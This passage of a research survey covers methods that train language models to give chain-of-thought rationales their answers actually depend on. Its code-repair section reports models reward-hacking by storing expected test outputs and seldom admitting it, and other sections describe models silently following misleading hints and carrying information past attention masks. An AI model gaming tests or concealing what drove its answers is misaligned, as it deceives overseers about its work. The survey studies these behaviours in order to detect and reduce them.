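Using separate models has a practical advantage. Wang and colleagues note in the PINTO paper that a single model trained to write both rationales and answers often performs worse than one trained only to answer, because the same parameters serve two different tasks. FRODO uses separate models, so training the second to follow false rationales cannot make the first more likely to write them.

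But evidence that the second model uses the rationale does not show how the first model produced it. Suppose the first model has learned that questions of the form "is X similar to Y" usually have the answer no. Given the question about Poseidon and Vulcan, it selects no before writing a rationale, then writes true sentences about the sea and fire that support that answer. The second model reads those sentences and answers no. If researchers swap in the rationale about two sea gods, the second model answers yes.

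This system would score a high indirect effect on the swap test, even though its answer came from a habit rather than the facts about the gods. The shortcut would now be in the first model instead of the second. FRODO's losses do not rule this out. The first model's DPO loss compares complete rationales without testing whether later sentences follow from earlier ones, and the second model's losses never change the first model. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their causal analysis does not evaluate a model's real internal reasoning process.

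Researchers could test the first model by changing a sentence partway through its rationale, as Lanham and colleagues did. If they change the first sentence to state that Vulcan was the god of the sea, the model should go on to write that he and Poseidon are alike. If it still concludes that they differ, without correcting the false sentence, its conclusion probably did not come from what it had written. If the indirect effect is high in the second model but these changes have little effect on the first model's conclusions, the shortcut would be in the first model.

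PINTO avoids part of this problem because its first model has to argue for every option, so it does not choose the answer. The small model chooses by comparing the rationales, but it does not explain its choice, so a person who reads the arguments for the blotter and the shirt pocket still has to guess why it preferred one over the other.

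## Training on counterfactual versions of the question

SCOTT and FRODO change the rationale while keeping the question fixed, but other methods change the question and train on how the model's answers change with it. For example, memorizing that Poseidon and Vulcan differ does not help a model answer whether they would differ if Vulcan had ruled the sea.

### Correct answers and consistent answers

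*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on pairs of questions about the same situation. The factual question asks what happened, and the counterfactual one asks what would have happened if one thing had been different.

The main example is a puzzle about a party where each guest gets between 1 and 12 candies. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4, and Bill is happy if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy, or if he gets at least 10. Suppose Anna gets 5, Bill gets 7 and Dave gets 3. The factual question is whether Dave is happy, and he is. The counterfactual question is whether Dave would still be happy if Anna were unhappy regardless of how many candies she got, and he would not be. Together, the two answers establish that Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's.

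| Is Dave happy? | And if Anna were unhappy? | What the two answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Dave is happy only because Anna is (correct) |
| yes | yes | Dave would have been happy anyway |
| no | yes | Anna's happiness is what keeps Dave unhappy |
| no | no | Dave is unhappy whatever Anna feels |

Correctness is how often the model answers each question correctly. Causal consistency is how often its two answers together imply the right relationship between cause and effect. For example, two models might each answer both questions about 100 parties like this one. The first gets both questions right for 50 parties and both wrong for the other 50. The second gets only the factual question right for 50 parties and only the counterfactual question right for the other 50. Both models get half of each kind of question wrong, but the first model's answers imply the correct role for Anna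 at 50 parties, while the second model's answers never do.

Hüyük and colleagues measure this with the necessity inconsistency rate. For each situation, the pair of answers implies that the cause was necessary, that it was not, or that the question does not apply because the cause or the effect is absent. The rate is the share of situations in which the model's pair implies the wrong one of these. In the example, it is 50% for the first model and 100% for the second. A matching rate for sufficiency concerns whether adding the cause would have produced the effect in situations where both are absent. Two more rates cover situations where only the cause or only the effect is present. The four rates average 25% for the first model and 37.5% for the second.

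### Three ways to train on question pairs

The simplest variant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model receives each question with the correct verdict and writes an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No", which the student learns to reproduce. Because the verdict comes first, the text after it can't affect the student's decision, so this variant trains the student to answer directly from the question.

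The second variant applies DPO to single questions. The model being trained writes several answers to each question, and correct answers are preferred over incorrect ones. Unlike FRODO's pairs, the resulting pairs contain the model's own mistakes.

The third variant, causal consistency feedback, also uses DPO, but the model answers both questions in one dialogue and the preferences apply to the joint answer. The score of a joint answer is the number of the four relationships it gets right. Applying the definitions gives these scores:

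| Factual answer | Counterfactual answer | Questions right | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 4 |
| right | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 2 |

A right counterfactual answer therefore counts for nothing unless the factual answer is right too. Preferences over single questions would reward it either way.

Hüyük and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3 mini on the candy puzzle. Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that kind of question but did not make the model more consistent about sufficiency. SFT on both kinds improved consistency and factual accuracy but not counterfactual accuracy. DPO on both kinds improved consistency less than it improved accuracy. Causal consistency feedback substantially improved consistency and both kinds of accuracy.

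### How far the improvement carries over

A model tested on the relationship it was trained on may have memorized the pattern. Hüyük and colleagues therefore also tested models on related ones, such as how Bill affects Dave after training on how Anna affects Dave. They used three applied problems: choosing a breast cancer treatment, identifying faults in power lines, and solving a GSM8K word problem. The table gives the average inconsistency rate relative to the untrained model, so 0.5 means training halved the rate and anything above 1 means training raised it. Each row averages the problems on which that test was possible.

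| Trained on | Tested on | SFT | DPO | Consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A → B | A → C | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| A → C | B → C | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A → B, B → C | A → C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A → C, A → B | B → C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A → C, B → C | A → B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training on both factual and counterfactual questions clearly helped. On the trained relationship, SFT and DPO on factual questions alone gave 0.73 and 0.72. The evidence for joint preferences is weaker. Consistency feedback beat ordinary DPO in four of the six rows, but it lost to SFT in four and was the best of the three methods only in the last two.

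All three variants made the model worse when the cause stayed the same and the effect changed. On the breast cancer problem, which uses yes/no questions, consistency feedback raised the average error rate from 26% to 77%, worse than guessing. The model may have applied the rule it learned for one treatment to another.

The results for the last two rows also conflict with those from the puzzle. In the puzzle, when A affected C both directly and through B, a model trained on A → C and A → B could hardly learn B → C. In the applied problems, the same test was one of the easier ones. With three problems and one model, it is hard to say which result is typical.

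All of these measures use only the yes or no extracted from each answer. A model that answers both questions consistently has probably learned something about how the effect depends on the cause, but it may have answered without using its written reasoning. Hüyük and colleagues did not alter that reasoning to see whether the answers would change.

### Questions with a hidden quantity

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that many questions described as counterfactual are too easy. To answer a true counterfactual question, the model must infer a hidden fact from what happened (abduction), change one condition while keeping that fact fixed (intervention), and work out the result (prediction). If the question states everything, the model can skip abduction and solve a new problem with different numbers. The candy puzzle is this easier kind because it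 states every guest's number of candies.

One of their word problems does require abduction. Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. The total is $353.88. What would 11 trays have cost?

The 6 trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. That leaves $3.00 in fees, so the fee is $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays cost $748, or $643.28 after the discount, and the fees add $5.50, for a total of $648.78. If the fee is given, only the second calculation is needed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 60% of such problems when the hidden quantity was stated and 39% when it was not. The 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 18% and 9%, respectively.

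The training questions use short Python functions instead of stories. The model sees the code, one input and its output, but not the value of a hidden variable. It must work out what a different input would have produced. Running the code gives the right answer, so a program can produce and score any number of questions. Often several hidden values fit the observed output, and the model must then list every possible answer.

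Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters only on functions with simple if-else branches. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote rationales for 5,500 questions, with up to eight attempts at each. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded the model for getting the full set of answers exactly right. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got exactly right. The last three columns show results on kinds of function that were not in the training data.

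| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden variables | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, SFT | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B, untrained | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 3B, SFT | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 3B, GRPO | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| 7B, untrained | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
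| 7B, SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

GRPO generalized better than SFT to new kinds of function at every model size. It also improved scores on the word problems, with larger gains in larger models, even though the training data contained only code. SFT did not improve those scores at any size.

The code results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that SFT lowers accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. SFT raised scores on longer branches and on three hidden variables at every model size, and lowered them only on while loops, for the two larger models. But the 7-billion-parameter student got only 2% of the while-loop questions right, compared with 63% for its teacher, so it had learned to handle the teacher's examples without learning the teacher's more general skill.

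GRPO's advantage did not extend to the smallest model, which reached 44% on simple branches with SFT but only 20% with GRPO. A likely reason is that the model rarely answered correctly at first, so many of its groups of responses gave no training signal. If each of the 24 responses to a question has a 5.3% chance of being right, 27% of groups will contain no right answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, whose responses have a 13.9% chance, only about 3% will.

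GRPO also received far more training than SFT in this comparison. SFT went through its 5,500 questions twice. GRPO ran for 1,500 steps, with 16 questions per step and 24 responses per question, for a total of 576,000 responses. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from the amount of training.

### What the written solutions reveal

Vashishtha and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, rate the written solutions for planning (working backward to the hidden value and then forward to the new answer) and execution (getting the computations right). GRPO-trained models had the highest planning scores on every kind of function, and their remaining errors on the harder kinds were often computational. SFT models planned much worse on unfamiliar functions. Some solutions tried every possible hidden value, and others assumed one because the problem looked too complex.

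The planning score partly reflects the researchers' preferences, because the rubric gives its lowest score to trying every possible value, a method that is slow but valid when there are few values. A judge that reads a solution also cannot tell whether the model used it to reach the answer. These small models probably need their written steps, because few of them could work out an unknown fee and a new total without writing anything down. A direct test would be to change the fee in the rationale about Ravi's trays from $0.50 to $1.00. A model that uses its rationale should then answer $654.28.

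The functions in these experiments come from a small set of templates. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) try to remove this limit by having a language model build larger causal systems as code, one variable at a time, with checks after each addition. They train models by rewarding correct answers about these systems. Most kinds of question require the model to predict every variable in the system, so it cannot earn the reward by guessing a single value. The researchers report that training on systems with meaningless variable names improved causal reasoning about medical content, and that trained models outperformed larger untrained ones from the same family. This is further evidence that practice on artificial questions can improve reasoning elsewhere, but it too is based on whether the answers are right.

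### Rewarding rationales that make the model predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward the rationale itself. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question with the trained model's rationale and answer. It then predicts what the trained model will answer to an altered question. The rationale passes if the prediction is right:

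$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\big]$$

Here $g$ is the simulator, $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original question, rationale and answer, $x_c$ is the altered question, and $y_c$ is the trained model's actual answer to it. The simulator is given the original answer and predicts the answer to the altered question, whereas in LAS, the earlier simulator-based measure, it predicts the answer to the original question.

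In most of the experiments, the original question contains a misleading or helpful cue and the altered question leaves it out. For example, one question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment next to the option "four times as much" marks it as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that this option was correct and chose it. After training, it worked out that the force would only double and wrote that the comment seemed wrong, but still chose "four times as much" because of the comment. The answer was still wrong, but a reader could now see why, and the simulator could predict that the model would choose "twice as much" without the comment.

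If a rationale fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state how the cue affected the answer, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. The model then trains on the passing rationale and answer $(r^+, y^+)$ and the failing ones $(r^-, y^-)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of the passing text, which DPO does not guarantee. The second term, with $\lambda = 0.4$, lowers the probability of the failing text. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. If $p$ is the probability of a whole rationale, it will usually be tiny, and the second term will have almost no effect. This would fit Hase and Potts' observation that values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 made little difference.

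The weight $R$ depends on a second prediction, which the simulator makes without seeing the rationale. If the rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse, the example gets a weight of 5. A rationale usually helps when the cue has changed the answer, so a large weight on such examples also trains the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the influence of the cues roughly constant in large models. A lower weight could reduce that influence.

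### Gains from simulation training

The score for cues balances two kinds of error. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly treats as unaffected. The score is the geometric mean of the two:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

A model scores near zero if its output either never or always states that it followed the cue.

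Hase and Potts trained models on six cues and tested them on six others, using two-option exam questions from MMLU. On the unfamiliar cues, scores for disclosing a cue's influence rose from 35% to 61% for Qwen3-4B, a large gain for a small model, and from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B. The 235-billion-parameter model did not clearly outperform a 30-billion-parameter one, which reported real influence more often but also reported influence that was not there.

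Rewriting failed rationales worked better than reinforcement learning with the same reward. For gpt-oss-120b, rewriting reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to do the same. On new cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning reached about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average rationale from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed the length.

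The method did much less for ordinary variations of a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about something similar. gpt-oss-120b became only about 2 points more predictable on these variations. On two of the four main datasets, even that gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than better rationales, and there was no gain on MMLU.

One explanation is that the model cannot predict which change it needs to explain. In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the altered question instead of the original one. The trained model then had to guess which cue to discuss, and when it guessed wrong, its rationale was useless to the simulator. Training also did not transfer between cues and ordinary variations in either direction.

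Cues *against* an option, where a comment marked it as incorrect, were difficult too. Training Qwen3-235B on these cues raised its score on them only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option. The model fitted the training examples with negative cues perfectly but generalized poorly to new questions.

These results may look better than they would on questions with more than two options. If a rationale mentions that a cue changed the answer, the simulator can infer that the original answer was the other option. With five options, four would remain possible unless the rationale also gave the answer the model would have chosen without the cue, as the one about the Sun did.

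Simulation training mainly improves disclosure, which is separate from whether the answer depends on the rationale. The comment about the Sun could determine the model's answer as soon as the model reads the question, and the rationale could still describe that influence accurately. The simulator would predict the model's answers as well as it would if they depended on the rationale. To test for dependence, researchers could delete the sentence in the rationale that accepts the comment, leave the comment in the question, and check whether the model still answers "four times as much".

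## Blocking the direct path from question to answer

Training on counterfactual rationales discourages the shortcut from question to answer because taking it then produces wrong answers. Another approach leaves the data and rewards unchanged and restricts what the answer can draw on or what the model can learn from. Jia and colleagues do this within GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to the same question.

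### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues list three properties that a faithful rationale needs. $P$ stands for the prompt, $C$ for the rationale and $A$ for the answer.

| Property | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H(A \mid C)$ is low | The rationale leaves little doubt about the answer |
| Completeness | $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$ | Given the rationale, the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer |
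| Necessity | $A$ depends causally on $C$ | Changing the rationale changes the answer |

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

A rationale can have one property and lack another. If a model remembers that Poseidon and Vulcan differ and also writes a true rationale about the sea and fire, the rationale is sufficient but not necessary. If a model answers "yes" only when both its rationale names something the gods have in common and a professor in the prompt says yes, the rationale is necessary because removing it changes the answer, but incomplete because the professor's opinion still affects the answer once the rationale is fixed. A model that answers at random satisfies completeness trivially, since its answers don't depend on the prompt.

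A rationale can be complete in this sense without disclosing everything that influenced the answer. For example, if a professor's opinion affects the answer only by making the rationale one-sided, the rationale meets the definition even if it never mentions the opinion.

### Entropy, masking and gradients

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the rationale to a separate reference model $q$ and compute the entropy of its answer, $H_q(A \mid C)$. With two possible answers, the entropy is 0.33 if the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if it splits them evenly. A rationale that simply states the answer will score well because it makes the entropy low.

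For the other two properties they use attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. They block the answer's attention to either the prompt or the rationale, then measure how far its probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\big) \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big)$$

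Suppose the model normally gives "no" a probability of 0.9. This falls to 0.8 when the model cannot use the prompt to produce the answer, and to 0.5 when it cannot use the rationale. KL-DE is then about 0.04 and KL-Nec about 0.37, so the answer depends much more on the rationale than on the prompt.

The gradient measures need no masking. For each token $t$, $g_t$ is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's vector, which shows how strongly a tiny change to the token would affect the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the rationale's share:

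$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t} \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

These are sums over tokens, so a longer rationale could raise Grad-Nec without making the answer depend more on the rationale. They also reflect only the effect of tiny changes, while the swap test replaces the whole rationale.

### A measure that ranked two models backwards

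Jia and colleagues tested the measures on Qwen3-8B and the larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept only the cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Four large language models judged whether each rationale acknowledged the hint's influence. 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's rationales did, compared with 54.3% of the distilled model's, so Qwen3-8B should score as more faithful. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but KL-Nec rated the distilled model as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant.

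Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own. However, the judges assessed disclosure, while KL-Nec is meant to measure dependence, so their verdicts and its scores need not agree. Zaman and Srivastava caution against relying only on hint tests for this reason. KL-Nec may also score open rationales low because they repeat the prompt. If a rationale repeats the hint that the professor favors option B, the model can still find B in the prompt when the rationale is hidden.

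The success of the other measures is also modest evidence, because with only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would produce the right order half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec also share a denominator, so when one rises the other tends to fall.

KL-DE has a different problem. On a model trained to repair code, it varied strongly and irregularly with the model's certainty about its answer. When a model is almost certain both with and without the mask, the divergence is near zero if the two answers agree and very large if they differ. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures, though the KL measures can still help when a model's weights are unavailable.

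### Four changes to the GRPO update

Jia and colleagues keep GRPO's sampling and scoring of responses and change only how the scores update the weights. *AtManRL* (2026) instead adds a reward, which it computes using a learned attention mask that finds the rationale tokens crucial to a correct answer.

The *update mask* prevents answer tokens from attending to prompt tokens during the training update. It sets $z_{ij}$, the attention score of token $i$ for token $j$, to $-\infty$ whenever $i$ is in the answer and $j$ is in the prompt. This creates a mismatch with generation, when answer tokens could attend to the prompt.

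The *gradient mask* avoids the mismatch. The answer still draws on the prompt, but the update cannot strengthen that connection directly. With $G_{ij} = 1$ for connections from answer to prompt and 0 for all others, the score becomes

$$\tilde z_{ij} = \operatorname{sg}(G_{ij} z_{ij}) + (1 - G_{ij})\, z_{ij}$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but stops gradients from passing through it.

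*CoT Gradient* restricts which positions can shape the weights. A model applies the same weights at every token, and normally every position contributes to the update. CoT Gradient keeps only the contributions from the rationale. For a layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and bias $b$, and a mask $m$ that is 1 at rationale positions and 0 elsewhere, the output is

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + (X \odot (1 - m))\operatorname{sg}(W) + b$$

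The output is the same as usual, and the answer can still attend to the question. Only the learning changes.

*FACT*, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. It finds a small change that makes the training loss worse:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}})$$

FACT adds this change to the prompt's representation and recomputes the update. This makes cues in the prompt less reliable, so the model should learn to depend on them less. But the rationale also draws on the prompt, so FACT may disturb good reasoning along with the shortcut from question to answer.

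The table shows how the overhead grows with the number of tokens $s$, attention heads $n_h$, layers $L$, prompt tokens $p$ and the width $d$ of the model's internal vectors. FACT applies its change at layer $\ell$.

| Method | Extra computation | Extra memory | Compatible with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | $s^2 n_h L$ | $s^2 n_h L$ | no |
| Gradient mask | $s^2 n_h L$ | $s^2 n_h L$ | no |
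| CoT Gradient | $s d^2 L$ | $s d L$ | yes |
| FACT | $(L - \ell)\, s d^2$ | $p d$ | yes |

FlashAttention is a standard technique that avoids storing the full table of attention values between tokens. Without it, long responses take a lot of memory. In the arithmetic experiment below, prompts and responses were limited to 512 tokens each, so the table for one attention head in one layer had at most about 1 million values. In the mathematics experiment, the limits were 1,024 and 10,000 tokens, so the table could reach 122 million values. Jia and colleagues found both masks infeasible in the mathematics experiment.

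### Arithmetic, code repair and mathematics

Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. The model trained with ordinary GRPO reached about that score and increasingly followed wrong guesses, though its rationales seldom contained them. All four changes made rationales contain the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also reached much higher accuracy than the other methods on problems with wrong guesses.

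Checking whether the rationale contains the guess is a weak test of disclosure, because a rationale that works out the sum correctly will contain a correct guess by coincidence. A better test was to alter the guess in either the prompt or the rationale and compare the effects on the answer. Under ordinary GRPO, answers depended more on the prompt as training went on. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, they depended on the rationale about as much as on the prompt, or more. FACT's results were less consistent.

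The second task was repairing faulty programs. The reward depended only on tests that the model could see, so it could pass them by storing the expected outputs instead of fixing the fault. Models trained with every method learned to do this. Gemma 3 4B passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Models trained with ordinary GRPO or the gradient mask almost never revealed in their rationales that they were storing outputs. Those trained with the other three methods revealed it much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient, and the pattern was similar for Gemma 3 12B.

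The main check counted a rationale as revealing the trick if it contained the stored outputs. In one example, the rationale described ordinary faults such as missing input checks, then included a "corrected" program that was just a list of stored outputs. A careful reader could notice this, but it was not stated in the rationale. A second check, with a language model as the judge, showed similar trends.

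For the third task, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They compared only ordinary GRPO and CoT Gradient.

| Task | CoT Gradient's rationales, compared with ordinary GRPO | CoT Gradient's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1B) | Contain the guess more often and affect the answer more | Higher when the guess is wrong |
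| Code repair (4B) | Reveal the stored outputs far more often | About 32% on hidden tests, as with ordinary GRPO |
| Mathematics (7B) | Reflect the hint in about 90% of answers that follow it | The same without hints, and equally prone to follow wrong ones |

CoT Gradient therefore made shortcuts easier to see, but in two of the three tasks it didn't stop the model from using them. On code, the model learned the shortcut even though the gradient mask blocks learning along the path the shortcut is supposed to take. The update can still change how the model represents the prompt and writes the rationale, and Gemma already had a working connection from prompt to answer before training began.

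### CASE's training data

In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on four versions of each example, then block the direct path from question to answer at inference. They define a process as faithful if the answer is independent of the question given the rationale, which Jia and colleagues call completeness.

| Version | Question | Rationale | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Is Poseidon similar to Vulcan? | sea god and fire god | no |
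| Counterfactual rationale | Is Poseidon similar to Vulcan? | two sea gods | yes |
| Biased question | The same, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is yes." | sea god and fire god | no |
| Empty question | (removed) | sea god and fire god | no |

The loss is the sum of the losses on the four versions. On the standard version, the model learns the rationale and the answer. On the other three, it learns only the answer, so it does not learn to write counterfactual rationales.

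The counterfactual version works like FRODO's counterfactual loss, but in a single model. The biased version adds training in the opposite behavior, keeping the answer the same when only the question changes. But its rationales were written without the professor's opinion, so it doesn't train the model to keep such a cue out of the rationale.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote the rationales. GPT-5.5 checked 500 examples per dataset and judged that at least 98.6% of both the standard and the counterfactual rationales supported their answers. Human annotators had rated SCOTT's rationales much lower, so the new ones seem to be much better training material, although the comparison is between a model's judgments and people's.

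### Masking the question in use

Once the model has written its rationale, CASE blocks attention from the answer to the question in every layer. The answer can still attend to the options in multiple-choice tasks and to 20% of the question in yes/no tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested training and masking separately on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. The table below averages their results over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The middle columns show how often the answer changed after each intervention, and the last shows the overall score used in their test of FoCus.

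| Version | Accuracy (%) | Dots replace the rationale (%) | Counterfactual rationale (%) | New question, same rationale (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.3 | 51 | 85 | 32 | 0.46 |
| Training only | 74.9 | 34 | 98 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Masking only | 69.4 | 68 | 89 | 17 | 0.65 |
| Both (CASE) | 74.9 | 72 | 93 | 13 | 0.69 |

The gain in accuracy came from training, and nearly all the gain in the overall score came from masking. After training without masking, the model almost always followed a counterfactual rationale. But when dots replaced the rationale, it kept its answer more often than before training, because it had learned to fall back on the question.

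CASE had the highest overall score in all 12 combinations, on average 37% above the best rival method in each. Part of this gain follows from the mask. If the answer cannot attend to the question, changing the question should have little effect on it, and removing the rationale leaves the model little information from which to produce it. The score confirms that the mask works but is not independent evidence that the model reasons differently.

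### What the answer loses

The sentence "Poseidon ruled the sea and Vulcan ruled fire" supports "no" if the question is whether the gods are similar, and "yes" if the question is whether they are different. If the question is hidden and the rationale does not state its conclusion, the model lacks the information to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore varied how much of the question they hid, using Llama-3.1-8B on StrategyQA.

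| Share of question hidden | Accuracy (%) | Answer changed by counterfactual rationale (%) | Answer changed by new question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8 | 99 | 23 |
| 40% | 73.8 | 94 | 24 |
| 80% | 76.6 | 83 | 48 |
| 100% | 71.4 | 75 | 65 |

They chose to hide 80%, partly because it gave the highest accuracy. The main results report that same score, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Accuracy was 73.0% with 70% hidden and 73.8% with 90% hidden, which suggests that some of the peak at 80% is due to chance.

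Hiding more of the question made the answer depend *more* on it, the opposite of the intended effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model finding it harder to keep a stable true/false decision with so little of the question, but instability cannot account for the whole effect. With the question fully hidden, the model was right 71.4% of the time, and two answers to the same rationale differed 65% of the time. If the answers depended only on the words of the rationale, both would be right at least 51% of the time (0.714²), so they could differ at most 49% of the time.

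### Information that passes through the mask

The new question probably reached the answer through the rationale's internal states, the numbers a model stores for each token and uses when processing later ones. The model computes these states while the question is still visible, so they can carry information about the question that the rationale's words do not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mask does not block this path.

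Other studies have found information passing through similar routes. *MEMENTO* (2026) studies models that replace blocks of earlier text with short summaries. A small network recovered the digits of a passcode with 60–70% accuracy from the stored states of a summary whose text was unrelated to the passcode. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a model could still retrieve a code after both the code and the instruction defining it had left the text it could attend to. Neither result shows that a model will routinely use this route to bypass its rationale. On the two ARC datasets, where the rationale and options usually determine the answer, replacing the question changed at most 4.4% of CASE's answers.

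Deleting the question and having the model read the rationale afresh would close this route. Wang and colleagues report that deletion worked worse than masking. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.8% with deletion and 94.4% with masking, and its overall faithfulness score was 0.37 with deletion and 0.65 with masking. But they also report that a new question changed 20% of the answers after deletion, compared with 0.2% under the mask. A deleted question should not affect the answer, so the test may not have removed it completely.

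Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer test in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a method similar to GRPO and removed the question before the model answered, both in training and in use. The reward was the log-probability of the right answer given only the rationale, minus the same quantity computed with the original model and its own rationale. For comparison, they trained a second version that kept the question in context when answering. The last column shows how much more accuracy the first version lost than the second when they damaged the rationales.

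| Dataset | Before training (%) | Question removed (%) | Question visible (%) | Extra loss from damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 4.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 11.2 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | −1.5 |

Removing the question lowered accuracy the most on MMLU, where two other versions of the training also stayed below 54%. A rationale of at most 150 tokens may not hold all the information needed to answer a broad exam question. The drop on GSM8K is less certain, because those two versions reached about 62% without the question. On the addition task, both models depended equally on the rationale, presumably because neither could add 15 numbers without writing out the steps.

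Even deleting the question guarantees only that the rationale is sufficient to predict the answer. Viteri and colleagues note that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. They found that the rationales also helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answer. This makes it unlikely that the rationales rely on a hidden code, but a rationale that simply stated the answer could also help GPT-2.

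### Masking in training and masking in use

Jia and colleagues' update mask hides the question from the answer during training, but not at inference. The model can then still take the shortcut from question to answer, so any benefit depends on what it has learned. CASE's mask blocks direct attention to the question at inference, whatever the model has learned, but the model may answer poorly if it has not been trained to answer that way.

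Masking without training lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model in Wang and colleagues' tests, from 85.6% to 80.8% on ARC-Easy and from 72.8% to 66.6% on ARC-Challenge. After CASE's training, the model scored 87.4% and 74.8% under the same mask. Across all 12 combinations, adding the mask to a trained model left average accuracy almost unchanged. The examples with an empty question may explain much of this, since they give the model practice at answering from the rationale alone.

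The update mask gives a model similar practice during reinforcement learning, so the model might also tolerate CASE's mask after training. To test this, researchers could apply CASE's mask to one model trained with ordinary GRPO and another trained with the update mask. If the second model lost less accuracy, it would have learned to get the information for its answer from the rationale, including the rationale's internal states. Deleting the question and recomputing those states would show how much of that information was in the rationale's words.

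## Whether the gains carry over, and what they cost

Measures of faithfulness often disagree. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the rationales flagged as unfaithful by the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A training method can therefore do well on the measure it was designed around but poorly on others. CASE, for example, hides the question while the model generates its answer, then scores well on a measure that checks whether changing the question has little effect on the answer.

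### Training on one measure and testing on the others

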